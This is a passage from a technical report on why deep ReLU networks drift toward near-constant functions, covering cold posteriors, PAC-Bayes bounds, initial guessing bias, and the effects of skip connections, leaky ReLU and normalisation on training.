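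Low complexity alone does not make a function easy to learn. In the preprint's experiments with five input bits and 16 training examples, Mingard and colleagues tested a function that is 1 when the last two bits agree. Its truth table is 1001 repeated eight times, yet it never appeared in 10^8 draws from the σ_w = 1 prior, and the trained networks generalised poorly on it. They did worse than chance on parity. With seven bits and 100 of the 128 inputs for training, the networks learned both functions well, so enough data can make up for a low prior probability.

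### What these experiments leave open about depth

Mingard and colleagues report that the ReLU prior barely changes with σ_w and that, at ten layers, it is almost the same as the tanh prior with σ_w = 1. Their results therefore support the claim that a ReLU network of moderate depth has a useful prior, at least for simple targets.

The comparison across depths used tanh networks, so it does not show that more ReLU layers would help. In the chaotic regime, extra layers weaken a tanh network's preference for simple functions. On MNIST and CIFAR10, tanh networks with larger σ_w or more layers had higher test errors, which agrees with the results for simple Boolean targets. However, these results concern a prior that becomes too complex, whereas extra layers make the prior of a ReLU network without bias terms too constant.

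Mingard and colleagues say they could not make the preference for simplicity much stronger, and warn that too strong a preference would make complex functions hard to find. Very deep ReLU networks have a further problem, because the extra probability they give to simple functions goes mostly to the two constant functions, which the labels rule out.

### Random image classifiers that favour a few classes

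The case against the standard prior comes from research on Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions of many parameter settings instead of using one. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) drew every parameter of ResNet-20, a convolutional network with skip connections, from a Gaussian prior with variance 1 and ran the network on the CIFAR10 training images. Each sampled network assigned most of its probability to the same few of the ten classes, whatever the image. Different samples favoured different classes, so their average prediction was close to uniform. A prior with He scaling gave similar results.

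They were trying to explain what they call the cold posterior effect. A Bayesian average weights each parameter setting w by the posterior density p(w | S). Raising this density to the power 1/τ, where τ is a "temperature", concentrates the weight on the best-fitting settings when τ is below 1. Ordinary Bayesian inference uses τ = 1. Setting τ = 0.1 has the same effect as counting every example ten times and raising the prior density to the tenth power. If the model and prior are right, τ = 1 should predict best on average. But ResNet-20 predicted much better at temperatures below 0.1, and a network that classified film reviews did best between about 0.01 and 0.2.

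Wenzel and colleagues first checked whether their sampling method was at fault. On artificial data generated from the prior itself, small ReLU networks with one to three layers did best at τ = 1, as theory requires, and a more exact sampler gave consistent results. This left the prior as a leading possible explanation. They proposed that the standard prior carries unintended information, and that its influence grows with the network's depth and capacity.

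Some of the evidence from Wenzel's group fits this idea. In fully connected networks trained on CIFAR10, the best temperature fell as they added layers. But it also fell as they widened the layers at a fixed depth of three, even though greater width, if anything, makes ReLU networks slightly less constant. Tests with smaller training sets, where the prior should matter most, gave different results for the image and text networks, and the group called these results inconclusive.

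### The reply about weight scale

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, reproduced the preference for one class with a similar network and a prior variance of 10. They argued that this preference is weak evidence about the quality of the prior. A classifier computes one number for each class and turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each number and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. If the weights are too large, the numbers are large too, and the class with the largest number gets nearly all the probability. With smaller weights, the same kind of network spread its probability over many classes.

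This explains the confidence of the predictions, but not why so many images favour the same class. Suppose a network's outputs for three classes are 4, 1 and 0. Softmax turns them into 94, 5 and 2 percent. Dividing the outputs by ten gives 41, 31 and 28 percent, and the first class is still the most likely. Wilson and Izmailov prove in an appendix that in ReLU networks without bias terms, the weight scale affects only the scale of the output, so it cannot change which class is most likely. They note that the proof does not cover the skip connections and batch normalisation of the network in their experiment, so smaller weights may have changed more than the output scale there.

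The reply about scale fails for yes/no outputs from networks without bias terms. Wenzel's measurement cannot show how often the winning class was the same, because it averaged softmax probabilities over all images instead of counting the winning classes.

Wilson and Izmailov's appendix reports that their random network's outputs for two different CIFAR10 images had an average correlation of about 0.9, compared with 0.82 for a linear model on the same images. If the outputs are roughly Gaussian, the higher-scoring of two given classes differs between two images in about 14 percent of draws for the network and 19 percent for the linear model. Much of the agreement between images was thus already present in the pixels, and this network added only a modest amount.

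### How quickly data override the preference

Wilson and Izmailov also argue that a prior's preference for one class disappears once the network sees data. They started from the badly scaled prior, sampled from the posterior after 10, 100 and 1,000 training examples, and found that the class probabilities adjusted quickly.

A few labels can overcome a strong prior preference for constant functions. Suppose a constant function gives each of ten classes a probability of 10 percent on every image, and a second fixed function gives the right class 90 percent. Each labelled example multiplies the odds in favour of the second function by nine, so ten examples are enough to overcome prior odds of a billion to one against it. With real data, the accurate function isn't fixed in advance, and fewer functions in the prior stay accurate as examples accumulate. But the labels reduce the odds of the constants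 at the same rate however large their initial share was.

Wilson and Izmailov add that the prior covariances between inputs, unlike the overall scale, still affect predictions even with very large datasets. In a small convolutional network with random weights, they found that images of the same handwritten digit had more similar outputs than images of different digits, which should help learning.

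This argument supports networks whose covariances still reflect how similar the inputs are. It counts against very deep ReLU networks without bias terms because their covariances are nearly equal, and more labels can't restore the missing information about which inputs are alike.

### Cold posteriors after 2020

The two groups also disagreed about what a cold posterior is. Wilson and Izmailov argued that it is an ordinary posterior for a model with a different likelihood, and that some tempering is to be expected because every model is wrong in some way. Wenzel and colleagues rejected the claim about the likelihood. The difficulty in classification is that class probabilities raised to the power 1/τ no longer add up to 1. Dividing by their sum fixes this, but the sum depends on the parameters, so the posterior changes too.

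Wenzel's group tried prior variances from 0.001 to 10, and temperatures below 1 helped at every one of them. A badly chosen weight scale therefore cannot fully explain why lower temperatures help.

Later studies did not settle on a single cause. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reports an experiment that strongly links the effect to the prior. It also shows that the effect can arise from the prior alone, from data augmentation alone (training on altered copies of the images), or from curation alone (selecting which examples enter the dataset). *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) considers priors placed directly on a network's predictions for the training inputs, instead of on its weights.

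*Priors Matter* (2025) found the same pattern in Bayesian Q-learning, where a network learns to estimate the value of actions. Average performance over 50 runs on a set of small video games was clearly better at lower temperatures. The paper also cites a theoretical result that tempering stops affecting predictions under certain conditions, including a large sample. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (November 2026) still described the effect as a sign that the Bayesian model might be misspecified.

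These studies make it plausible that standard weight priors are flawed, but they do not show that the preference for constant functions is the flaw. That preference fades after a few labels, so the covariances are more likely to cause lasting harm.

### What the constants cost in a PAC-Bayes bound

A PAC-Bayes bound turns the prior probability of the observed labels into a guarantee about errors on new inputs. Mingard and colleagues use a version for networks drawn from the prior and kept only if they fit all m training labels. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, the average error of these networks on new inputs is at most

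1 − exp( −[ ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ) ] / (m − 1) ).

If random networks often produce the observed labels, P(S) is large, so ln(1/P(S)) is small and the bound is low.

The table applies the bound to 64 distinct inputs with δ = 0.01. It compares a uniformly random truth table with a very wide, 1,000-layer network that has no bias terms. The figures are this report's own calculations, and those for the network use the deep limit.

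| Training labels | ln(1/P(S)), deep network | Error bound, deep network | ln(1/P(S)), random table | Error bound, random table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 zeros | 0.7 | 15% | 44 | 57% |
| 60 zeros, 4 ones | 21 | 39% | 44 | 57% |
| 32 zeros, 32 ones | 51 | 62% | 44 | 57% |

The deep network has a large advantage over the random table if all the labels are the same, and a smaller one if they are lopsided. It gives balanced labels a lower probability than the random table does, and both error bounds are then worse than the 50 percent error of guessing. A prior can do much better on balanced labels if it favours the right balanced function. Under the Zipf's law that Valle Pérez and colleagues found for shallow networks, the thousandth most common function has a probability of about 1/89,000. The negative natural log of the probability of labels from that function would be at most 11.4, and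 the error bound would be 28 percent.

The constants themselves account for little of the deep network's cost. When both labels occur, P(S) = ε Q(S), so the cost splits into two parts:

ln(1/P(S)) = ln(1/ε) + ln(1/Q(S)).

For seven input bits and 1,000 layers, ε is about 1.4 percent, so ln(1/ε) contributes only 4.3 of the total of 51. Nearly all of the rest comes from treating the 64 labels as independent coin tosses, because the non-constant functions have lost their structure. Making the network ten times deeper would add only 2.3.

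With σ_w² = 1 and σ_b = 1, the constants loosen the bound much more. The angles between inputs shrink by about 30 percent per layer, so ln(1/ε) grows by about 0.35 per layer, or 35 over a hundred layers. The bound gets worse with depth even though the predictions, and therefore the error it limits, barely change.

Anyone who expects both labels to occur can remove the ln(1/ε) term from the bound by excluding the constant functions before seeing any data and using Q as the prior. This leaves the predictions unchanged. The ln(1/Q(S)) term remains, and only a prior whose non-constant functions resemble the target can reduce it.

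## Training networks that start out nearly constant

Unlike Bayesian conditioning, which only selects among random networks, gradient descent changes the weights of one random network, so it could learn to separate inputs that the network barely distinguishes at initialization. In practice, however, plain ReLU networks with dozens of layers often learn slowly or not at all. Several design features that make deep networks trainable also limit how similar the representations of different inputs become.

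### Forty-five networks after one pass through the data

Jakub and Nica tested whether the angle between inputs in an untrained ReLU network predicts the network's accuracy after training. They had already predicted the final angle between two perpendicular inputs for 45 networks, and they trained each of these ten times on each of three image datasets: MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR10. Networks with smaller predicted angles tended to have lower test accuracy.

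The workshop paper by Jakub and Nica lists the accuracy of each network but prints many of them next to the wrong depth and width. The right network can be identified from the parameter count in the same row. Guessing would give 10 percent accuracy. With the rows corrected, the average test accuracies for networks with 50 units per layer are as follows.

| Hidden layers L | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR10 |
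|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 84% | 35% |
| 15 | 93% | 81% | 26% |
| 20 | 92% | 80% | 23% |
| 40 | 52% | 51% | 17% |
| 50 | 24% | 22% | 15% |

With 30 hidden layers, MNIST accuracy also rose with width, from 31 percent at 15 units per layer to 79 percent at 30 units and 88 percent at 100 units. This fits the prediction that angles shrink faster in narrow networks, although narrow networks also have fewer parameters to learn with. At 40 layers, widening from 50 to 75 units made no clear difference, and accuracy varied between runs of the same network with a standard deviation of 12 to 14 points.

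Every network trained for only one pass through the data (one epoch), at the same learning rate. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the deep networks would have caught up with more training or would have fitted the training images and still failed on new ones. Slow learning seems more likely, because a network has little chance to memorise anything in one pass.

### Small angles or small gradients

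Caesar trained 100 networks per setting on MNIST for two epochs, with 64 units per layer and a learning rate chosen in a pilot run. ReLU networks with He-scaled weights reached 91 percent test accuracy with 32 hidden layers and 49 percent with 96. None of the 96-layer networks reached 85 percent accuracy even on the training images, so they were failing to learn rather than overfitting.

Vanishing gradients are an obvious possible cause of difficulty in training these networks. Backpropagation computes gradients by passing them backward through the same random layers that carried the signal forward. Caesar shows that the squared length of a gradient follows the same random walk as the squared distance between two nearby inputs. By Caesar's formula, the typical squared gradient length in a ReLU network of width 64 falls to about 2 percent of its starting value over 96 layers.

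Slightly larger weights prevent this loss, but 96-layer networks with those weights still reached only 48 percent. Without bias terms, the weight scale does not affect the angles between inputs, so the larger weights repaired the gradients but left the angles unchanged. This suggests that the similarity of the inputs' signals held these networks back more than the size of the gradients did.

### Initial guessing bias

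A second line of research starts from how an untrained classifier sorts a whole dataset into classes. In *Initial Guessing Bias*, Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2024) showed that an untrained ReLU network often puts most inputs in one class, even if the classes are equally common and the network has no bias terms. They called this skew initial guessing bias. The favoured class varies from one random draw of the weights to the next.

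Their networks have one output per class and choose the class with the largest output. With the weights fixed, each output varies from input to input around some centre. If the centres of two outputs are far apart compared with this variation, the same output wins for nearly every input. Francazi and colleagues measure the skew by the ratio

γ = (variance of the centre over random networks) / (variance of the output over inputs).

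The centres differ from zero because ReLU outputs share a positive mean across inputs. Francazi and colleagues proved that, in a network with one very wide hidden layer and centred data, the skew appears exactly when the hidden units' average output over the data is not zero. Linear and tanh units average zero on such data, so they produce no skew. Scaling pixel values to between 0 and 1 can create a skew with any of these units, much as coding bits as 0 and 1 makes inputs more alike.

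Depth doesn't start the skew, but in ReLU networks it increases γ without limit. Bassi, Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Meets Trainability*, connected this result to the correlation map. For inputs that start out perpendicular, they proved that in very wide networks

c = γ/(1 + γ), or equivalently γ = c/(1 − c).

Initial guessing bias is therefore the collapse described in terms of a dataset. The shared-number model's flat distribution at c = 1/2 corresponds to γ = 1. The next table converts the correlations of a ReLU network without bias terms into γ and the chance that, with two classes, the network assigns at least 90 percent of inputs to the same class.

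| Hidden layers L | c | γ | Chance of a 90 percent majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.318 | 0.47 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.494 | 0.98 | 19% |
| 5 | 0.736 | 2.8 | 44% |
| 10 | 0.872 | 6.8 | 62% |
| 100 | 0.996 | 280 | 94% |

Real images are more alike than random inputs, which strengthens the skew. Francazi and colleagues also found the skew in convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers, and in a pre-trained image classifier whose final layer they had replaced with a random one. In the classifier, the skew was stronger when the random part had several layers.

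### How long the skew lasts

A skewed network cannot be accurate on balanced data. If 90 percent of its answers are "cat" and only half of the pictures show cats, at least 40 percent of its answers are wrong. In general, Francazi and colleagues note that accuracy is at most

1 − (largest share of inputs in one class − 1/number of classes).

Training must therefore remove the skew before accuracy can rise far. To see how long this takes, they trained an MLP-mixer, which applies small fully connected networks to patches of an image, to tell dogs from cats. They varied γ by adding an offset to the pixel values. The larger γ was, the longer the skew lasted and the longer accuracy took to improve. Other architectures behaved similarly. But an offset also increases the norm of the inputs, which can slow gradient descent for other reasons.

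Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues (2025), in *Where You Place the Norm Matters*, avoided this problem by taking random initialisations of a single architecture, a ReLU network with one hidden layer, and sorting them by whether their initial predictions were balanced or skewed toward one class. The two groups converged at different speeds. In the skewed group, accuracy on the initially favoured class stayed well above accuracy on the other class throughout early training. Anyone who picks hyperparameters from short runs may therefore choose settings that suit only one class.

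But a skewed start can be better than a balanced one. Bassi and colleagues trained tanh networks on two-class Fashion-MNIST at several weight scales. The networks at the edge of chaos, where gradients neither vanish nor explode, started out with the strongest skew, lost it quickly and learned fastest. Those that started out balanced were in the chaotic regime, where gradients explode, and they did poorly. Bassi and colleagues conclude that a heavily skewed start is best, provided training can remove the skew.

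This conclusion is too strong for deep ReLU networks. Caesar's 96-layer networks were at or very near the ReLU edge of chaos and still failed to learn. The tanh comparison shows that stable gradients matter more than a balanced start, but it doesn't show that the skew itself helps, because changing the weight scale of a tanh network changes both the gradients and the skew.

Weight scale matters once training begins, even in ReLU networks without bias terms. Bassi and colleagues point out that gradients vanish with depth if σ_w² is below 2 and explode if it is above 2. With large weights, softmax gives almost all the probability to one class. Examples of that class then produce almost no gradient, while examples of the other classes produce very large ones.

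The loss function can also keep the skew in place. *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth, 2025) examined two losses designed to tolerate wrong labels, called Blurry and Piecewise-zero. Both can stop guiding training when the network starts out skewed, probably because they discount examples with labels to which the network assigns very low probability. At a skewed start, these include most examples outside the favoured classes.

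### Gradient descent compared with random sampling

A deep network could do badly because gradient descent struggles to train it, or because most of the functions it can compute that fit the data are poor. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, separated these explanations by using two methods to find networks that fit the same training images. They trained some by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using a few examples at a time. They found the others by drawing random weights until a network labeled every training image correctly, which amounts to sampling from the Bayesian posterior.

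Random sampling is feasible only for very small training sets. In one experiment, Peleg and Hein used LeNet, a small convolutional network with ReLU units, and 16 MNIST images, eight of zeros and eight of sevens. They collected 2,000 networks by random sampling and 2,000 by training. The sampled networks averaged 82.8 percent accuracy on test images, and the trained networks averaged 96.3 percent.

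An earlier study by Chiang and colleagues had found little difference between the two methods. Peleg and Hein traced this to the study's starting weights, which were so large that SGD practically stopped once it had fitted the training images. With those weights, SGD reached only 83.6 percent accuracy. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from sampled networks that already fitted every training image, average accuracy rose from 82.5 to 95 percent.

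Widening the layers helped the trained networks but made almost no difference to the sampled ones. The chance that a random network fits the training set didn't change with width either. The last two results are expected from infinite-width theory, since P(f) approaches a limit as width grows.

Adding depth, by contrast, made the networks worse in most cases. Peleg and Hein compared LeNet versions with two to five layers of weights, and ran similar tests on fully connected and residual networks. The sampled networks got worse with every increase in depth. The networks trained with SGD stayed the same on easy pairs such as 0 and 7, but generally got worse on 3 and 5 and on CIFAR10 pairs. Because depth harmed both kinds of network, Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture.

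They also found that deeper random networks fit the training labels less often, and took this to mean that such networks compute more complex functions. It could also be because deeper ReLU networks compute constant functions more often, and no constant function could fit the training images, which were split evenly between two classes. Constant functions can't explain the lower test accuracy of the sampled networks, since all of these networks fit both labels. That result agrees with the prediction that non-constant functions get rougher with depth.

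The evidence is limited to shallow networks and a few dozen training images. Peleg and Hein shortened each network by removing its largest layer, so the deeper LeNets also had many more parameters. The deepest MNIST version had 4,753 and the shallowest had 198. They note that deeper networks often generalise better when there is enough data, and they do not claim that depth is harmful in general.

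### What very wide and very deep networks learn

For extremely wide networks, theory can follow training itself. The weights barely move, and the neural tangent kernel determines how a gradient step on one example changes the output on another. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Deep Residual Networks Generalize Better than Deep Feedforward Networks?*, calculated this kernel for plain ReLU networks as depth grows, with σ_w² = 2 and no bias terms. After division by L, it approaches

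1 for two identical inputs, and 1/4 for any two different inputs.

In the limit, a step that changes the output on one image changes the output on every other image by a quarter as much, however similar the two images are. The network can still fit its training labels, because each example affects its own output most, but it predicts the same value for every new input. Huang and colleagues show that this value is zero if the labels +1 and −1 are equally common. The Bayesian calculation for very deep networks likewise gave every new input the average label.

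This limit also shows why a single epoch cannot separate slow learning from poor generalisation. If a network processes each image once and learns nothing from it that applies to similar images, it will do badly on the next image whether it comes from the training set or the test set. Only repeated passes over the training set would reveal that the network can memorise. However, Jakub and Nica's deepest networks had about as many layers as units per layer, so the theory for very wide networks describes them only loosely.

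Huang and colleagues tested the kernels on two tasks, telling zeros from eights in MNIST and aeroplanes from ships in CIFAR10. They used 200 or 2,000 training images and depths from 1 to 2,000. Every kernel fitted all the training images. For plain networks, test accuracy fell with depth, and with 200 images it was no better than chance once depth reached about 1,000 layers. The larger training set delayed the decline. At any finite depth, the kernel still depends slightly on how similar two inputs are, and a classifier trained on more data can make use of that.

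Residual networks, which have skip connections, kept nearly the same accuracy at all depths. Huang and colleagues multiply the new part of each layer by a factor s before adding it to the layer's input. They proved that with s = 1/L, where L is the number of layers, an infinitely deep residual network has the same kernel as one with a single layer. This explains why extra depth does no harm, but not why it often helps in practice. On the CIFAR10 task, this kernel did best at two layers. With s = 1/√L, the best depth was about 15 layers.

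Huang and colleagues show that very deep plain networks fail to generalise if the width is effectively unlimited and the weights hardly move. They acknowledge that real networks train under more complicated conditions than the kernel theory assumes. Their result does not establish whether a network of ordinary width could avoid this failure by learning better features.

### Skip connections and reshaped activations

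Skip connections and reshaped activation functions both reduce how much each layer raises the correlation between inputs. In Huang's residual networks, the residual branch contributes s²/(1 + s²) of the signal's variance at each layer, so the correlation rises by only that fraction of the increase in an ordinary ReLU layer.

A leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a slope a between 0 and 1 instead of setting them to zero. This keeps part of the negative contribution from units where two inputs disagree in sign. Repeating the derivation for ReLU with this change shows that the rise is multiplied by

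(1 − a)²/(1 + a²).

The factor is 1 for ordinary ReLU and 0 for a linear layer. The sum of these factors over all layers is roughly the number of ordinary ReLU layers that would make inputs equally alike. The table gives this sum for 100 layers at infinite width, along with the final angle between two inputs that start out perpendicular. The figures come from the correlation map and do not appear in the cited papers.

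| Network with 100 layers | Equivalent ordinary ReLU layers | Final angle |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU | 100 | 4.9° |
| Leaky ReLU, a = 0.01 | 98 | 5.0° |
| Leaky ReLU, a = 0.62 | 10 | 31° |
| Residual, s = 1 | 50 | 9° |
| Residual, s = 1/√L | 1 | 75° |
| Residual, s = 1/L | 0.01 | 90° |

A skip connection alone (s = 1) only modestly slows the collapse. To stop it, what each layer adds to its input must shrink as the network gets deeper. Leaky ReLU must likewise get closer to linear with depth. A negative-side slope of a = 0.01 has almost no effect, but if 1 − a shrinks like 1/√L in a network of depth L, the total rise in correlation stays bounded however large L is.

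In 2021, Martens and colleagues proposed reshaping activation functions to train deep networks without skip connections or normalisation. Li, Nica and Roy showed in 2022 that leaky ReLUs can keep the final angle above zero if their slope depends on the size of the network.

Caesar tested this remedy by training 96-layer networks on MNIST. Leaky ReLU networks with a slope of 0.01 reached 51 percent accuracy, about the same as ordinary ReLU. Networks with a slope adjusted to the depth averaged 92.5 percent, not counting the 21 of 100 runs that diverged. At a third of the learning rate, all 100 runs succeeded and averaged 91 percent. At 32 layers, the adjusted networks reached 85 percent training accuracy in 211 steps, compared with 573 for ordinary ReLU. Caesar's method also changes the scale of the first layer's weights, so the slope may not account for all of the improvement.

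Removing most of the collapse took these networks from failing to learn to learning well. If the collapse were mainly a useful preference for simple functions, this should have made them worse. But MNIST is an easy task and two epochs is a short training run, so the result is stronger evidence about whether deep networks can learn than about how well they finally generalise.

Removing the whole effect would also be a mistake, since some loss of angle seems unavoidable with nonlinear layers. A leaky ReLU network with a slope of 1 would be linear and could compute no more than a perceptron. In Caesar's training runs, accuracy was best when the network compressed the range of similarities between inputs somewhat, by up to a factor of about e.

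### Normalisation before or after ReLU

Normalisation layers work differently from skip connections and reshaped activations, and their effect depends on where they stand. Francazi and colleagues studied two kinds in their 2025 paper. Batch normalisation subtracts each unit's average over a group of inputs and rescales what remains. Layer normalisation takes one input at a time and subtracts the average over all units in the layer. They proved what each does to the initial skew of very wide ReLU networks:

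| Type | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | Mild skew that does not grow with depth | Balanced |
| Layer normalisation | Skew that grows with depth | Balanced |

The correlation map explains all four results. Layer normalisation applied before ReLU only rescales the signal, because the average over a wide layer is already zero for each input. The collapse therefore continues unchanged. Layer normalisation applied after ReLU removes the positive mean that all inputs share, so perpendicular inputs stay perpendicular and the untrained network doesn't favour any class.

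Batch normalisation removes what the inputs' signals have in common, whether it comes before or after ReLU. If it comes before, the last ReLU layer reintroduces a positive mean, and typical inputs reach the output with a correlation of 1/π. This corresponds to γ = 0.47 at any depth, the same value as for a network with one hidden layer. The same paper cites a 2020 proof by Daneshmand and colleagues that batch normalisation prevents rank collapse, in which the signals of all inputs come to point in the same direction.

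But subtracting the mean has a cost that the skew does not reveal. If k is the correlation after an ordinary ReLU layer, removing the shared mean changes it to

(k − 1/π)/(1 − 1/π).

At c = 1, the slope of this new map is π/(π − 1), or about 1.47, so the gap between two very similar inputs grows by about 47 percent per layer. For n = 100, the expected average sensitivity after ten such layers is about 27, compared with 5.2 for ordinary ReLU and 50 for a uniformly random table. Very deep networks of this kind start out close to random tables instead of constant functions. This calculation is not in the cited papers, but it is consistent with a point that Francazi and colleagues take from earlier work, that no choice of weight and bias scales puts a network with batch normalisation at the edge of chaos.

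At moderate depth, a balanced start can still help. Francazi and colleagues trained ResNet-9, a small residual network, on CIFAR10 with batch normalisation either before ReLU, as is standard, or after it. With normalisation after ReLU, the network started out less skewed, learned faster, and kept an advantage on test images even where the training curves later came together. Skip connections probably help here, because they slow both the separation of similar inputs and the collapse.

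### Deep networks in 2026

Modern deep networks are rarely just stacks of plain ReLU layers. Most large language models are transformers, which combine fully connected layers with skip connections, normalisation and attention, an operation that mixes information between positions in a text. A calculation showing that 100 plain layers collapse therefore doesn't imply that a 100-layer transformer starts out nearly constant.

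The remedies may work differently than their names suggest. Francazi and colleagues note that newer language models such as LLaMA apply RMSNorm before each sublayer. RMSNorm rescales a signal without subtracting its mean, so it leaves the angles between inputs unchanged and cannot prevent the collapse by itself.

Normalisation helps a great deal, however, when combined with skip connections. It keeps the size of each layer's new contribution fixed, while the sum carried by the skip connections keeps growing. In a simplified network with ReLU layers and no attention, layer l therefore raises the correlation by only 1/(l + 1) of the amount an ordinary ReLU layer would. Over 100 layers, the combined effect equals that of 4.2 ordinary layers, and two perpendicular inputs end up about 50 degrees apart. The total grows like the logarithm of depth, so such a network collapses very slowly. These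 figures, too, come from applying the correlation map.

Experiments show that the same underlying problem occurs in vision transformers as well as fully connected networks. Bassi and colleagues removed the normalisation and skip connections from a vision transformer and found the same transition between vanishing and exploding gradients as in simpler networks. They also fine-tuned a large pretrained vision transformer with these components intact. Reducing all its weights made it strongly favour a few classes, while enlarging them weakened this preference, and both changes hindered training. The network trained best at its original scale, where it mildly favoured some classes.

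Attention can cause failures that the ReLU correlation map does not cover. In *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*, Giorlandino and Goldt (2026) develop a theory of how signals travel through untrained transformers. Their theory describes two ways self-attention can fail and predicts which scales of weights and residual connections allow smooth training.
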